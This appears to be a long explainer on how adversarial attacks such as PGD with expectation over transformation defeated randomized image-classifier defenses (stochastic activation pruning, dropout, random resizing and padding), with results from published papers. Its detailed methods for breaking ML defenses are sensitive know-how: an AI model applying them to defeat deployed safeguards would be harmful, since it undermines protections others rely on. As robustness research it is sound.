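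Stochastic activation pruning breaks the first condition because the probability of dropping an activation depends on its size, which depends on the image. Averaged gradients omit the image's effect on those probabilities, but they were still accurate enough to defeat the defense. BPDA also leaves an error that averaging can't remove, because with more samples the estimate converges to the mean gradient of the smooth stand-in, which may differ from the true one.

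When the conditions hold, an average of $m$ sampled gradients is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla H$ for every $m$, including $m=1$, so a single sample is noisy but not systematically wrong.

### PGD with EOT

The attack has two main settings, the number of steps $k$ and the number of samples per step $m$. Gao and colleagues write PGD-$k$ and EOT-$m$ for them. Against a budget $\epsilon$ in the maximum norm, it runs as follows:

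1. Start at $x^0$, which is either the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. At each step $t$, draw fresh values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ from the defense's distribution.
3. Compute the gradient for each value and average them: $\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(x^t;\theta_j),y)$.
4. Update the image: $x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(\hat g)\right)$.
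5. After $k$ steps, classify the final image with new draws that the attack has not used.

In step 4, the attacker must average the gradients before taking the sign. The attack requires $k\times m$ gradient computations. On a large enough GPU, the $m$ samples can run in parallel, so EOT-10 need not take ten times as long. According to the appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper, this advantage disappears if the attacker's batch of images already fills the memory.

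*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a defense that cleans images with a noisy iterative process, reports that attackers in the 2018–2020 literature typically used 10 to 30 samples. It argues that an attacker should declare success only after using enough samples to approximate the expected decision boundary well.

The final check is still an issue for recent defenses that remove perturbations with a diffusion model, an image generator that adds noise and then removes it. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) plots the loss for one image during an attack. The loss levelled off after about 20 steps, but it was much lower when the classifier first gave a wrong answer, so stopping the attack at that point makes the outcome more volatile. When the correct label's score was well separated from the highest score of any wrong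 label, 50 runs of the defense were enough to settle the prediction.

### Averaging across steps

An attacker can also average without EOT, by taking many small steps with one sample each. For the entry whose mean is 0.1 of its standard deviation, each step moves the colour value in the right direction 54 percent of the time and in the wrong direction 46 percent of the time, for an average gain of 0.08 of a step. After 100 steps, the value has drifted about 8 step sizes in the right direction, with a random spread of about 10. After 1,000 steps, the drift is about 80 and the spread about 32. The drift eventually exceeds the spread because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread grows only with the square root.

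Taking many single-sample steps works only slightly worse than EOT. After 100 such steps, the value is on the right side of its starting point about 79 percent of the time, against 84 percent for one step that averages 100 samples. Gao and colleagues call this effect an implicit expectation across iterations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already seen something similar with BPDA, whose inexact gradients still produced adversarial examples when averaged over many steps.

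This calculation leaves out the perturbation budget. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and a step size of $2/255$, the edge is only four steps away. The value moves back and forth between the two edges, and whenever a step would take it past one, the projection discards part of the accumulated drift. If the mean and noise of the gradient stay constant, the value's average position settles about a quarter of the way to the correct edge, however long the attack runs.

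Smaller steps solve this. With steps 16 times smaller, the edge is 64 step sizes away, and the average position settles at about 91 percent of the distance after some 800 steps. Alternatively, the attacker can keep the step size of $2/255$ and average 25 gradient samples at each step, which brings the average position to about 80 percent of the distance within a few dozen steps.

Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern when they attacked randomized smoothing. PGD with one sample did better with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones. They conjecture that EOT's lower variance lets the attack take larger steps safely.

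Averaging across steps has a weakness that EOT avoids: single-sample sign steps add up to the average of the signs, which can differ from the sign of the average. For the entry that is $-1$ on 90 percent of draws and $+20$ on the rest, 100 single-sample steps would drift 80 step sizes in the wrong direction, and taking more or smaller steps would not help. Averaging across steps therefore needs noise that is roughly symmetric around its mean.

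### What optimization theory guarantees

The standard result on noisy gradients comes from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. They consider someone who wants to minimize a function but has access only to noisy gradients. An attacker fits this description by minimizing $-H$. Ghadimi and Lan assume that:

- the function's gradient changes smoothly, at a rate of at most $\beta$ per unit of distance;
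- each noisy gradient equals the true gradient on average;
- the expected squared distance between the noisy and true gradients is at most $\sigma^2$;
- the search may go anywhere, and each step is a plain multiple of the noisy gradient, without signs or projection.

Suppose the function is also convex, which for an attacker means that the average loss $H$ is concave in the image. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the optimum. If the method runs for $T$ steps with a suitable step size and returns one of the points it visited, chosen at random, the expected gap to the optimum is at most

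$$\frac{\beta D^2}{T}+\frac{2D\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Sitawarin and colleagues cite this bound in the short form $O(1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T})$ to explain why high variance weakens attacks. Without noise, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but halving the noise term $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ takes four times as many steps. The bound uses a step size equal to the smaller of $1/\beta$ and $D/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, so noisier gradients call for smaller steps here too.

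The bound also describes the choice between more steps and more samples per step. Averaging $m$ samples per step replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so the second term becomes $2D\sigma/\sqrt{mT}$, which depends only on the total number of gradients, $mT$. The first term depends only on the number of steps, $T$. In theory, an attacker with a fixed number of gradients should therefore use one sample per step.

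Neural networks violate several of the theorem's assumptions. Their loss is not concave in the image, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD repeatedly, the runs ended at many different local peaks. For nonconvex functions, Ghadimi and Lan prove only that the gradient becomes small, which also happens at flat points that are not maxima. Many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $\beta$ exists. PGD also differs from the method in the theorem because it projects each step back into the budget and uses only the signs of the gradient. Attackers still use signs because they work well, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that signed gradients gave much stronger attacks than raw ones.

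So the bound is a reasonable guide to why variance matters, but its advice to use one sample per step has to be tested.

### Attacks with and without EOT

Gao and colleagues ran that test in 2022. They began with a simple defense that rotates each image by a random angle between $-90$ and 90 degrees, and attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of $8/255$. Every attack used 50 gradients in total. PGD succeeded on 100 percent of images both with 10 steps and 5 samples per step and with 50 steps and 1 sample per step. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, both succeeded on 99.0 percent.

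They then took five published defenses that earlier researchers had broken using EOT. They reran the original attack code with one sample per step and changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size. With EOT, every attack had a 100 percent success rate.

| Defense | What is random | With EOT: steps × samples (step size) | Without EOT: steps (step size) | Success without EOT |
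|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Position of 30 crops | 1,000 × 30 (0.1) | 1,000 (0.001) | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Image size and padding | 1,000 × 30 (0.1) | 200 (0.1) | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Which activations survive | 500 × 10 (0.1) | 500 (0.1) | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | Nothing | 100 × 1,000 (0.01) | 40,000 (0.1/255) | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | Noise in the detection test | 100 × 40 (0.2/255) | 4,000 (0.1/255) | 96.1% |

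The attacks use different optimizers, so the step sizes are comparable only within a row.

Gao and colleagues conclude that standard attacks break these defenses if they take more and smaller steps. That fits k-winners-take-all and statistical detection well. Random cropping needed a step size 100 times smaller but no extra steps, even though the attack used one crop per step while the defense still voted over 30. The attacks on resizing and activation pruning needed neither change. Against resizing, an attack that used 200 gradients worked as well as one that used 30,000. The simplest explanation is that gradients from different draws were mostly similar for these two defenses, so there was little noise to average out.

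Only the first three rows are randomized classifiers. The k-winners-take-all defense is deterministic: it keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This produces a jagged function whose gradients are useless, so Tramèr and colleagues added random noise to the image in their attack to estimate an average local slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this defense is not stochastic and included it because the earlier attack relied so heavily on EOT. Statistical detection adds Gaussian noise to test whether a prediction is suspiciously stable, since adversarial examples tend to be more stable under noise than natural images. An attacker has to get past this randomized detector as well as change the label.

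The evidence that published randomized classifiers were too predictable for attacks to need EOT therefore comes from three 2018 defenses, the rotation experiment, and a similar test on random noise injection. It is convincing for those defenses. It means that EOT's success against a defense does not prove that the defense had made PGD useless. An evaluator who ran ordinary PGD for only a few large steps could have reported robustness that a longer run would have shown to be false.

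Averaging helped more when the defense added more noise. Gao and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained for randomized smoothing, again with a budget of $8/255$ and aiming for a particular wrong label. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, single-sample PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 times the attacker's budget, EOT was clearly better. An attack that took 100 steps with 10 samples each succeeded on 40.3 percent of images, compared with 34.8 percent for one that used the same 1,000 gradients in single-sample steps.

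This contradicts the advice from the convergence bound, probably because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient and projects each step back into the budget. The step size may also explain part of the gap. The smallest of the four values Gao and colleagues tried was $0.5/255$, which reaches the edge of the budget in only 16 steps and may still be too large for single samples. They also found that EOT helped more when the attack had to reach a particular label, since that goal is stricter and benefits from more precise gradients.

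The effect is much larger in the more recent *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense based on filtered transformations of the image and tests it against PGD with 5, 10 and 20 gradient samples per step. Robust accuracy fell at every budget as the number of samples rose. Going from 5 samples to 20 lowered it by about 6 percentage points at a budget of $1/255$ and by about 19 points at $8/255$. The number of steps stayed fixed, so the 20-sample attack used four times as many gradients, and using the additional gradients for more steps might have produced some of the same gain. At $8/255$, going from 10 samples to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so the attack had not converged and the defense's true robust accuracy is probably lower than the figure at 20 samples.

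## How were stochastic activation pruning and inference-time dropout defeated?

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) and inference-time dropout both switch off a random part of the network's activations each time it runs. Both looked strong in their inventors' tests, but stronger attacks later broke them. The published SAP results are detailed enough to estimate how much each weakness in the testing contributed to its apparent robustness.

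### What SAP does to a layer

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, start from a network that someone has already trained. Let one of its layers output the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$. SAP makes $r$ random draws from them, with replacement, and each draw picks activation $j$ with probability

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

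Activations that no draw picks become zero. SAP divides each of the others by its probability of being picked at least once, $1-(1-p_j)^r$. With activations of 5, 3 and 2 and two draws, this gives:

| Activation | Picked by one draw | Kept after two draws | Value if kept | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 5.88 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 2 |

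The division keeps each layer's mean output for a given input to that layer the same as it would be without SAP. If the whole network were linear, its average output would equal the undefended network's.

Real networks are not linear. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts the second and third activations from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative. For activations of 5, 3 and 2, it outputs 0. Under SAP, its output is positive whenever the first activation survives, and averages about 2.1. Errors like this accumulate through the layers, but Dhillon and colleagues found that with enough draws the pruned network still behaves much like the original.

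Their main setting, SAP-100, makes as many draws as the layer has activations. In a large layer, this keeps an activation of average size 63 percent of the time, one five times that size 99 percent of the time, and one a tenth of that size about 10 percent of the time.

SAP preferentially drops small activations, which is why it does limited damage to a network that never trained with it. Some later papers describe this backwards. Athalye and colleagues write that SAP drops neurons with probability proportional to their size, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, call $p_j$ the probability of pruning. Wang and colleagues print the correct formulas, so their error is probably only in the wording.

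### The case for SAP and its first tests

Dhillon and colleagues treat attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which the attacker wants a high loss and the defender a low one. The best strategies in such games are generally mixed, meaning that each player picks its move at random. This supports using some randomness, but not SAP's particular distribution, which the paper doesn't derive from the game. A stronger, practical argument is that anyone can add SAP to an existing network without retraining it.

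They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small convolutional network that classified 89.8 percent of clean images correctly. Most of their attacks took a single step along an averaged gradient, usually over 100 random draws. They also ran an iterative attack on SAP-100 with 10 draws per step. The table gives accuracy under the iterative attack, with the budget in colour steps out of 256.

| Budget | Undefended network | SAP-100, attacked through its own gradients | SAP-100, attacked through the undefended network |
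|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The last column should have been a warning, because an attacker who ignored SAP and computed the perturbation on the original network did much more damage than one who used the defended network's gradients. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern, in which attacks that don't use the model's own gradients beat attacks that do, as one of five signs of obfuscated gradients. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to gradients that were noisier and took more computation. One backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, so a single step with 1,000 draws would have taken about six hours.

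They also tested SAP on agents that play Atari games. Without an attack, SAP lowered the score in all six games, by 4.5 to 65.8 percent. Under attack, it raised the score in almost every case. Adding SAP to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy by almost 8 percentage points at budgets of 16 and 32, where the changes to the image are large.

### The 2018 attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with projected gradient descent and averaged 10 gradient samples at each step. They also had to stabilize the backward pass, where division by numbers very close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9 percent at a budget of 0.015 and to 0 percent at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the example ten times out of ten, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10 percent.

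Athalye and colleagues' explanation of why the original tests failed does not match the SAP paper. They write that Dhillon and colleagues took only a single step, and that a gradient from one random draw is ineffective. But the SAP paper includes the iterative attack above, and its attacks average over many draws. Athalye and colleagues may have been describing an earlier draft. The iterative attack was still very short. It took steps of one colour value and only as many steps as the budget allowed, so at a budget of 4 it took four steps.

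### How much each flaw explains

The two groups used nearly the same budget (4/256 is 0.0156) and the same 10 samples per step, yet one measured 76.7 percent accuracy and the other 9 percent. Too little averaging therefore can't be the main reason for the difference. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues later broke SAP with one sample per step.

The number of attack steps matters much more. Even with no defense and no randomness, the four-step attack left ResNet-20 with 31 percent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues regard 1 percent accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.015 as no better than a standard model, so the four-step attack overestimated the undefended network's accuracy under attack by roughly 30 percentage points.

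Noise weakens an attack that takes few steps. With four steps of one colour value and a budget of 4, a pixel reaches the edge of its range only if all four steps go the same way. For the pixel in the previous section, whose gradient has a mean one tenth of its standard deviation, an average of 10 samples gives the right sign 62 percent of the time. After four steps, the pixel has moved an average of one colour value in the right direction, which is a quarter of the budget.

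At a budget of 4, replacing SAP's own gradients with those of the undefended network lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 50.8 percent without adding any steps, so about 26 points of SAP's apparent robustness came from noisy or numerically broken gradients. The other 42 points, from 50.8 down to 9, came mostly from running the attack for too few steps and partly from the mismatch between the undefended network and the defended one. This split is rough because Athalye and colleagues measured the 9 percent on a wide ResNet, which is larger than the ResNet-20 used for the other figures.

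The effects of noise and numerical instability are harder to separate, but the SAP paper offers a clue. Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations, scaling them by random factors, and pruning weights with SAP's sampling rule. None of these gave any real protection, and they did not explain why only SAP worked. Of these methods, only SAP multiplies activations by large factors that depend on the image. An activation a thousandth of the layer's average survives about once in 1,000 runs, and SAP then multiplies it by about 1,000. The forward pass is unharmed, because the result is an ordinary number. But the backward pass uses the factor itself, so a few activations can swamp the gradient. Weight pruning uses similar factors, but they multiply fixed weights and do not depend on the image. Instability in the gradient would therefore explain why SAP alone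 seemed robust, although nobody appears to have tested SAP with the instability fixed and everything else unchanged.

### Dropout as a detector

Dropout sets each activation in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, regardless of its size, and scales up the rest. It is a standard way to prevent overfitting during training and is normally turned off afterwards. Leaving it on at inference makes the network's output random.

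Feinman, Curtin and colleagues used this randomness to flag suspicious inputs in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout on and measured how much the outputs varied. The idea is based on a result that dropout networks approximate a Bayesian model, whose predictions vary more far from its training data. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also reported that dropout uncertainty could be used to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones.

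The variance was usually higher for adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, 92.9 percent of the images made with one strong attack had a higher variance than the originals. But when an attack continued well past the decision boundary, only 4 percent of the images had a higher variance, because far inside the wrong region the network gives the same wrong answer whichever activations dropout removes. To catch these images, Feinman and colleagues added a second test, which checks whether the network's last-layer activations resemble those of training images with the same label. The combined detector ranked a random adversarial image above a random harmless one 85.5 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.6 percent on MNIST. None of the attacks in their tests tried to evade the detector.

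Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did try. They used 30 runs per image, and measured the variance as

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_i(x)\|^2-\left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the vector of label probabilities from run $i$ and $L$ is the number of runs. On MNIST the detector raised an alarm when $U$ exceeded 0.02. If every run is fully confident and 29 of 30 agree, $U$ is 0.064, so a single dissenting run sets off the alarm. An attacker has to fool the network 30 times out of 30.

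Their first attempt combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked that. The detector still caught 60 percent of the images, because the variance and the classifier's scores were on such different scales that no weighting between them worked. They then dropped the detector from the objective. Instead they sampled $K$ dropout networks, held them fixed, and minimized the sum of their losses:

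$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\left(\max_{i\neq t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

Here $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants and $Z_j(x')_i$ is network $j$'s raw score for label $i$. Each term falls until the score for $t$ exceeds every other label's score by the margin $\kappa$. If every sampled network confidently returns $t$, a new one probably will too, so the variance is low without the attacker having to minimize it. The attack succeeded on 98 percent of images. It is essentially expectation over transformation with a fixed set of sampled networks instead of fresh samples.

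The attack needed larger perturbations. The mean Euclidean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the change was becoming noticeable, and fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten they studied that was not completely broken, and they considered randomization the most promising direction for further work.

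The extra distance makes the attack harder. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with noise of standard deviation $s$, an input must lie about $3.2s$ past the boundary to have a 98 percent chance of being misclassified in all 30 runs. The defender must run the model 30 times per image and accept some false alarms, and gains nothing if the attacker's budget covers the extra distance.

Later work found another weakness in dropout uncertainty. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes "holes", regions where a dropout network is confident about meaningless images, and an attack that finds them without gradients. Using several dropout networks together covered some of the holes. The dropout detector remained in use, and *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies it to recordings of brain activity.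 That paper describes the detector, combined with the density test, as the most robust of ten defenses. The ranking is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's results but leaves out their 98 percent success rate.

### Dropout as a defense

Dhillon and colleagues tested dropout alongside SAP and found that it gave little protection. Dropout quickly reduced accuracy at larger budgets when applied to a network trained without it. Networks trained with dropout did about as well as the undefended one. Dhillon and colleagues suspected that dropout training teaches the network to give similar answers whichever activations are missing.

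Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion later in 2018. Their defensive dropout applies dropout at test time to one fully connected layer near the output, using the highest rate that keeps clean accuracy within a set tolerance. On MNIST, it cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, from 100 to 13.9 percent. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43.3 percent of the time against defensive dropout, compared with 77.8 percent against SAP at similar clean accuracy.

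Wang and colleagues explained this result by the variance of the gradients, which grew with the dropout rate and was much larger than under SAP. Athalye and colleagues would call these stochastic gradients, and they are a reason to distrust the test. The attacker knew the dropout rates and computed gradients on sampled sub-networks, but Wang and colleagues do not describe averaging them. Part of the gain also came from using dropout during training. Against a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, this alone lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 15.9 percent, and adding dropout at test time lowered it only to 13.9 percent.

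A year later, several of the same researchers retested the method in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*. They ran projected gradient descent for 100 steps on a similar CIFAR-10 network and recorded how often the attack failed, averaged over several budgets:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Spread of the gradient | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.2% | 0 | 29.2% |
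| SAP, one layer | 79.2% | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 79.1% | 0.11 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 78.7% | 0.23 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.0% | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise before each convolution | 78.0% | 0.64 | 39.9% |

At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded every time against SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise. Averaging 10 gradients per step helped only slightly. Turning the randomness off and attacking the fixed network worked about as well as averaging, with a tenth of the computation. The same method had already done best against SAP in 2018. It works because all the random versions are variations on one central network.

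Defensive dropout most likely looked so strong the year before because an attack that minimizes the perturbation stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, where a new dropout pattern can easily restore the correct label. Projected gradient descent uses the whole perturbation budget and ends up well past the boundary. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) found the same effect in a network with a little Gaussian noise added to its weights. The network resisted adversarial examples surprisingly well when the attack only had to cause a wrong answer, with no added margin. As the required margin grew, the protection weakened, and averaging up to 50 noisy copies only slowed the decline.

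### Does some protection survive averaging?

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, argue that the attacker can reduce the advantage of randomness but cannot remove it. The attacker computes a direction from one set of draws, and the defender classifies with another. Even with unlimited samples, the attacker's direction will not match the gradient of the particular network that classifies the input. In their experiments, more attack samples lowered accuracy, including for dropout networks on CIFAR-10.

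The argument overlooks a cancellation that appears in their own equations. Split the gradient of the correct label's lead into a mean $\mu$ and noise $n$, as in the previous section. An attacker with unlimited samples moves against $\mu$. Per unit of distance, the lead then shrinks by

$$(\mu+n)\cdot\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|},$$

which averages to $\|\mu\|$, exactly the rate for the averaged network. The noise makes the angle larger, but it also makes the gradient longer, and the two effects cancel on average. What remains is variation from draw to draw, the same blur around an unmoved boundary as in the one-dimensional example. Däubener and Fischer use this cancellation to explain why the number of draws at inference doesn't matter. In their CIFAR-10 test with a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy under attack was 47.2 percent with one draw and 47.0 percent with 100. The calculation assumes a locally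 linear network, as theirs does.

### Noise in weights and activations since 2019

Later defenses mostly made the noise trainable. Parametric noise injection, from 2019, adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Däubener and Fischer cite it as a stochastic network that stays more robust than its deterministic counterpart even under strong attacks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, retested it on ImageNet against 10-step projected gradient descent with five restarts. They averaged 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that they trained on 100 of the classes, and 5 for DeiT-S, a transformer that they fine-tuned on all 1,000. These are the results for noise in the weights, with one learned noise level per layer:

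| Network and budget | No noise | Noise, plain attack | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

All 16 versions of the noise looked better than the baseline under the plain attack and worse when the attack averaged gradients over the noise. The defense had shown none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and many papers had treated the absence of those signs as proof that their gradients were sound. Averaging mattered a great deal here, unlike for stochastic activation pruning (SAP), probably because the attack had only 10 steps in which to average out the noise.

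The noise hid the networks' weaknesses and also made them less robust than networks without noise. The networks with noise were more accurate on clean images, by up to 4.4 percentage points for ResNet-50 at the larger budget. The noise may have caused both effects by weakening the adversarial examples used in training, so that the networks learned to resist an easier attack, but Popovic and colleagues did not test this.

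The measured robustness of other noise defenses depends heavily on the attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, for a defense that injects random noise into the network, an attack optimized over many noisy passes reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0 percent, while one optimized over a single pass leaves it at about 40 percent or more. *Defensive Tensorization* (2021), which randomizes the weights in a compressed representation, adopted the SAP attack's summed gradients and 500 steps for its own tests.

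Researchers still propose such defenses. A survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), lists trainable random weights among current methods. In June 2026, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* proposed adding noise to the activations that is correlated across neurons. Under AutoPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that tunes its own step size, accuracy at a budget of 0.166 was 55 percent with correlated noise, 24 percent with equal independent noise on every neuron, and 0 percent with none. Under the Square attack, which uses no gradients, correlated noise had a much smaller advantage, and only at the largest budget. If the network had become harder to fool, the advantage should be similar under both attacks, so some of the gain under AutoPGD probably comes from noisy gradients. Repeating the AutoPGD test with many gradients averaged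 at each step, as Popovic and colleagues did for parametric noise, would show how much of the gain remains.

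## How was random resizing and padding defeated?

Stochastic activation pruning and dropout act inside the network, but a defense can randomize the input image instead. The best-known example is random resizing and padding, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). It was one of the seven ICLR 2018 defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients.

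The defense randomly alters each image before passing it to an existing classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. For each query it picks a random whole number $r$ from 299 to 330, resizes the image to $r$ by $r$, places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 square, and fills the rest with zeros. The classifier can process the larger square without retraining because convolutional layers accept images of any size. On ImageNet images that four networks had all classified correctly, accuracy with the defense stayed between 97.3 and 99.3 percent.

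### 12,528 patterns

An image of side $r$ fits into the square at $331-r+1$ horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. The number of possible patterns is therefore

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(331-r+1)^2=33^2+32^2+\dots+2^2=\frac{33\cdot 34\cdot 67}{6}-1=12{,}528.$$

The fraction is the sum of the first 33 squares, and subtracting 1 removes $1^2$ because the smallest term in the count is $2^2$. The patterns are not equally likely. The smallest size, 299, has 1,089 positions, and the largest, 330, has 4. If every size has the same chance, a given pattern comes up on average once in 128 queries at size 330 and once in about 35,000 at size 299.

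### How one pixel can undo a perturbation

A perturbation works by matching the sign of the gradient at each pixel. In the linear classifier from the first section, where every weight has magnitude 0.1, a perturbation that matched every sign raised the score by more than 9. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel, each pixel's change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight instead. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.17 in either direction. The shift has little effect on the photograph itself because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

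Resizing has a similar effect. Stretching an image from 330 to 331 pixels gradually shifts the perturbation out of alignment and, in places, blends neighbouring pixels so that positive and negative changes cancel.

Xie and colleagues tested this by enlarging the images to 330 pixels, which leaves only four positions in the square. They attacked Inception-v3, a standard image network, at three of the positions and then classified the images at the fourth. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy was 0.8 percent at the three attacked positions and 70.2 percent at the fourth. Resizing the images by one pixel, instead of moving them, raised accuracy from 2.6 to 97.8 percent.

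This experiment involved no randomness, so it tested only how fragile the perturbations were. They were fragile partly because Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, the other iterative attack in the paper, both minimize the perturbation and so stop just past the decision boundary. The same weakness had made defensive dropout look more robust than it was.

### The 2017 competition

The defense had its greatest success in a contest that Google Brain organized for the 2017 NeurIPS conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). The organizers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defense on 5,000 new images. Attacks could change each colour value in a pixel by no more than a set limit, which ranged from 4 to 16 steps. The attackers could neither see nor query the defenses.

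For its competition entry, Xie's team put its random layers in front of an adversarially trained network. It narrowed the range of image sizes to 310 to 330 pixels, which leaves 3,794 resizing and padding patterns, added random mirror flips, and averaged the predictions over 30 random draws. The entry classified 92.4 percent of the attacked images correctly and came second of 107. The same network without the random layers scored 77.3 percent and came 56th.

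Those scores are averages over 156 attacks, many of them weak. Against the most damaging attack, the entry had 25.2 percent accuracy, compared with 1.9 percent for the network alone. The random layers therefore helped against attackers without access to the defense, but the defense still misclassified about three in four images under that attack.

### What the inventors tried

Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew more. These attackers computed gradients on the undefended network, on the network with one fixed pattern (the image unresized in the centre of the square), or on the network with 21 fixed patterns, which combined five sizes with five positions. One of the 21 used size 331, which the defense never draws. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, first on the version the attacker used and then on the randomized defense.

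| Gradients computed on | Single step, budget 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 33.0% → 52.4% | 0% → 98.3% | 0% → 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 34.7% → 51.8% | 1.1% → 98.2% | 1.1% → 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 30.4% → 32.8% | 0.6% → 81.3% | 0.6% → 62.9% |

The single-step attack reduced accuracy more than the two iterative attacks did, to 32.8 percent for the defended Inception-v3 and 21.7 percent for ResNet-v2-101. Athalye and colleagues list single-step attacks outperforming iterative ones as another of their five signs of obfuscated gradients, although the comparison is loose here because the iterative attacks were designed to keep their perturbations small. The undefended Inception-v3 kept 33.0 percent, almost the same as the defended one, so the random layers added nothing against a single-step attacker who averaged over 21 patterns.

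Xie and colleagues agreed that the strongest attacker would consider every resizing and padding pattern. They ruled this out as "computationally impossible", because fooling the network under all 12,528 at once would take an extremely long time and "may not even converge".

### Fixed patterns and fresh patterns

The results in the two iterative columns resemble those of a network that has memorized its training data. The perturbation has 268,203 adjustable values, one for each colour value of the image, and the attack tunes them against the same 21 patterns at every step. It can therefore lower accuracy by exploiting quirks of those 21 that no other pattern shares. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 0.6 percent on the patterns it had seen, but only to 62.9 percent on new ones. The gap was far wider with one pattern, as expected with a smaller training set. The single-step attack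 had almost no gap with 21 patterns, since one step gives it little opportunity to fit their quirks.

The fixed set also changes what the attacker is maximizing. Let $t_1,\dots,t_{21}$ be the fixed patterns and $t_\theta$ a random one. The two objectives are

$$\frac{1}{21}\sum_{j=1}^{21}L(f(t_j(x)),y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(f(t_\theta(x)),y)\right].$$

An attacker who uses a fixed set of resizing and padding patterns has the exact gradient of the loss on those patterns, and running more steps only fits the adversarial example more closely to them. An attacker who draws new patterns at each step has a noisy gradient of the average loss over all possible patterns, which is the loss that matters. Effects specific to one pattern rarely recur, while effects common to all the patterns push the example in the same direction at every step.

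Attacks that use a fixed set of random samples sometimes succeed. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector did, but it required every sampled network to misclassify the input with high confidence.

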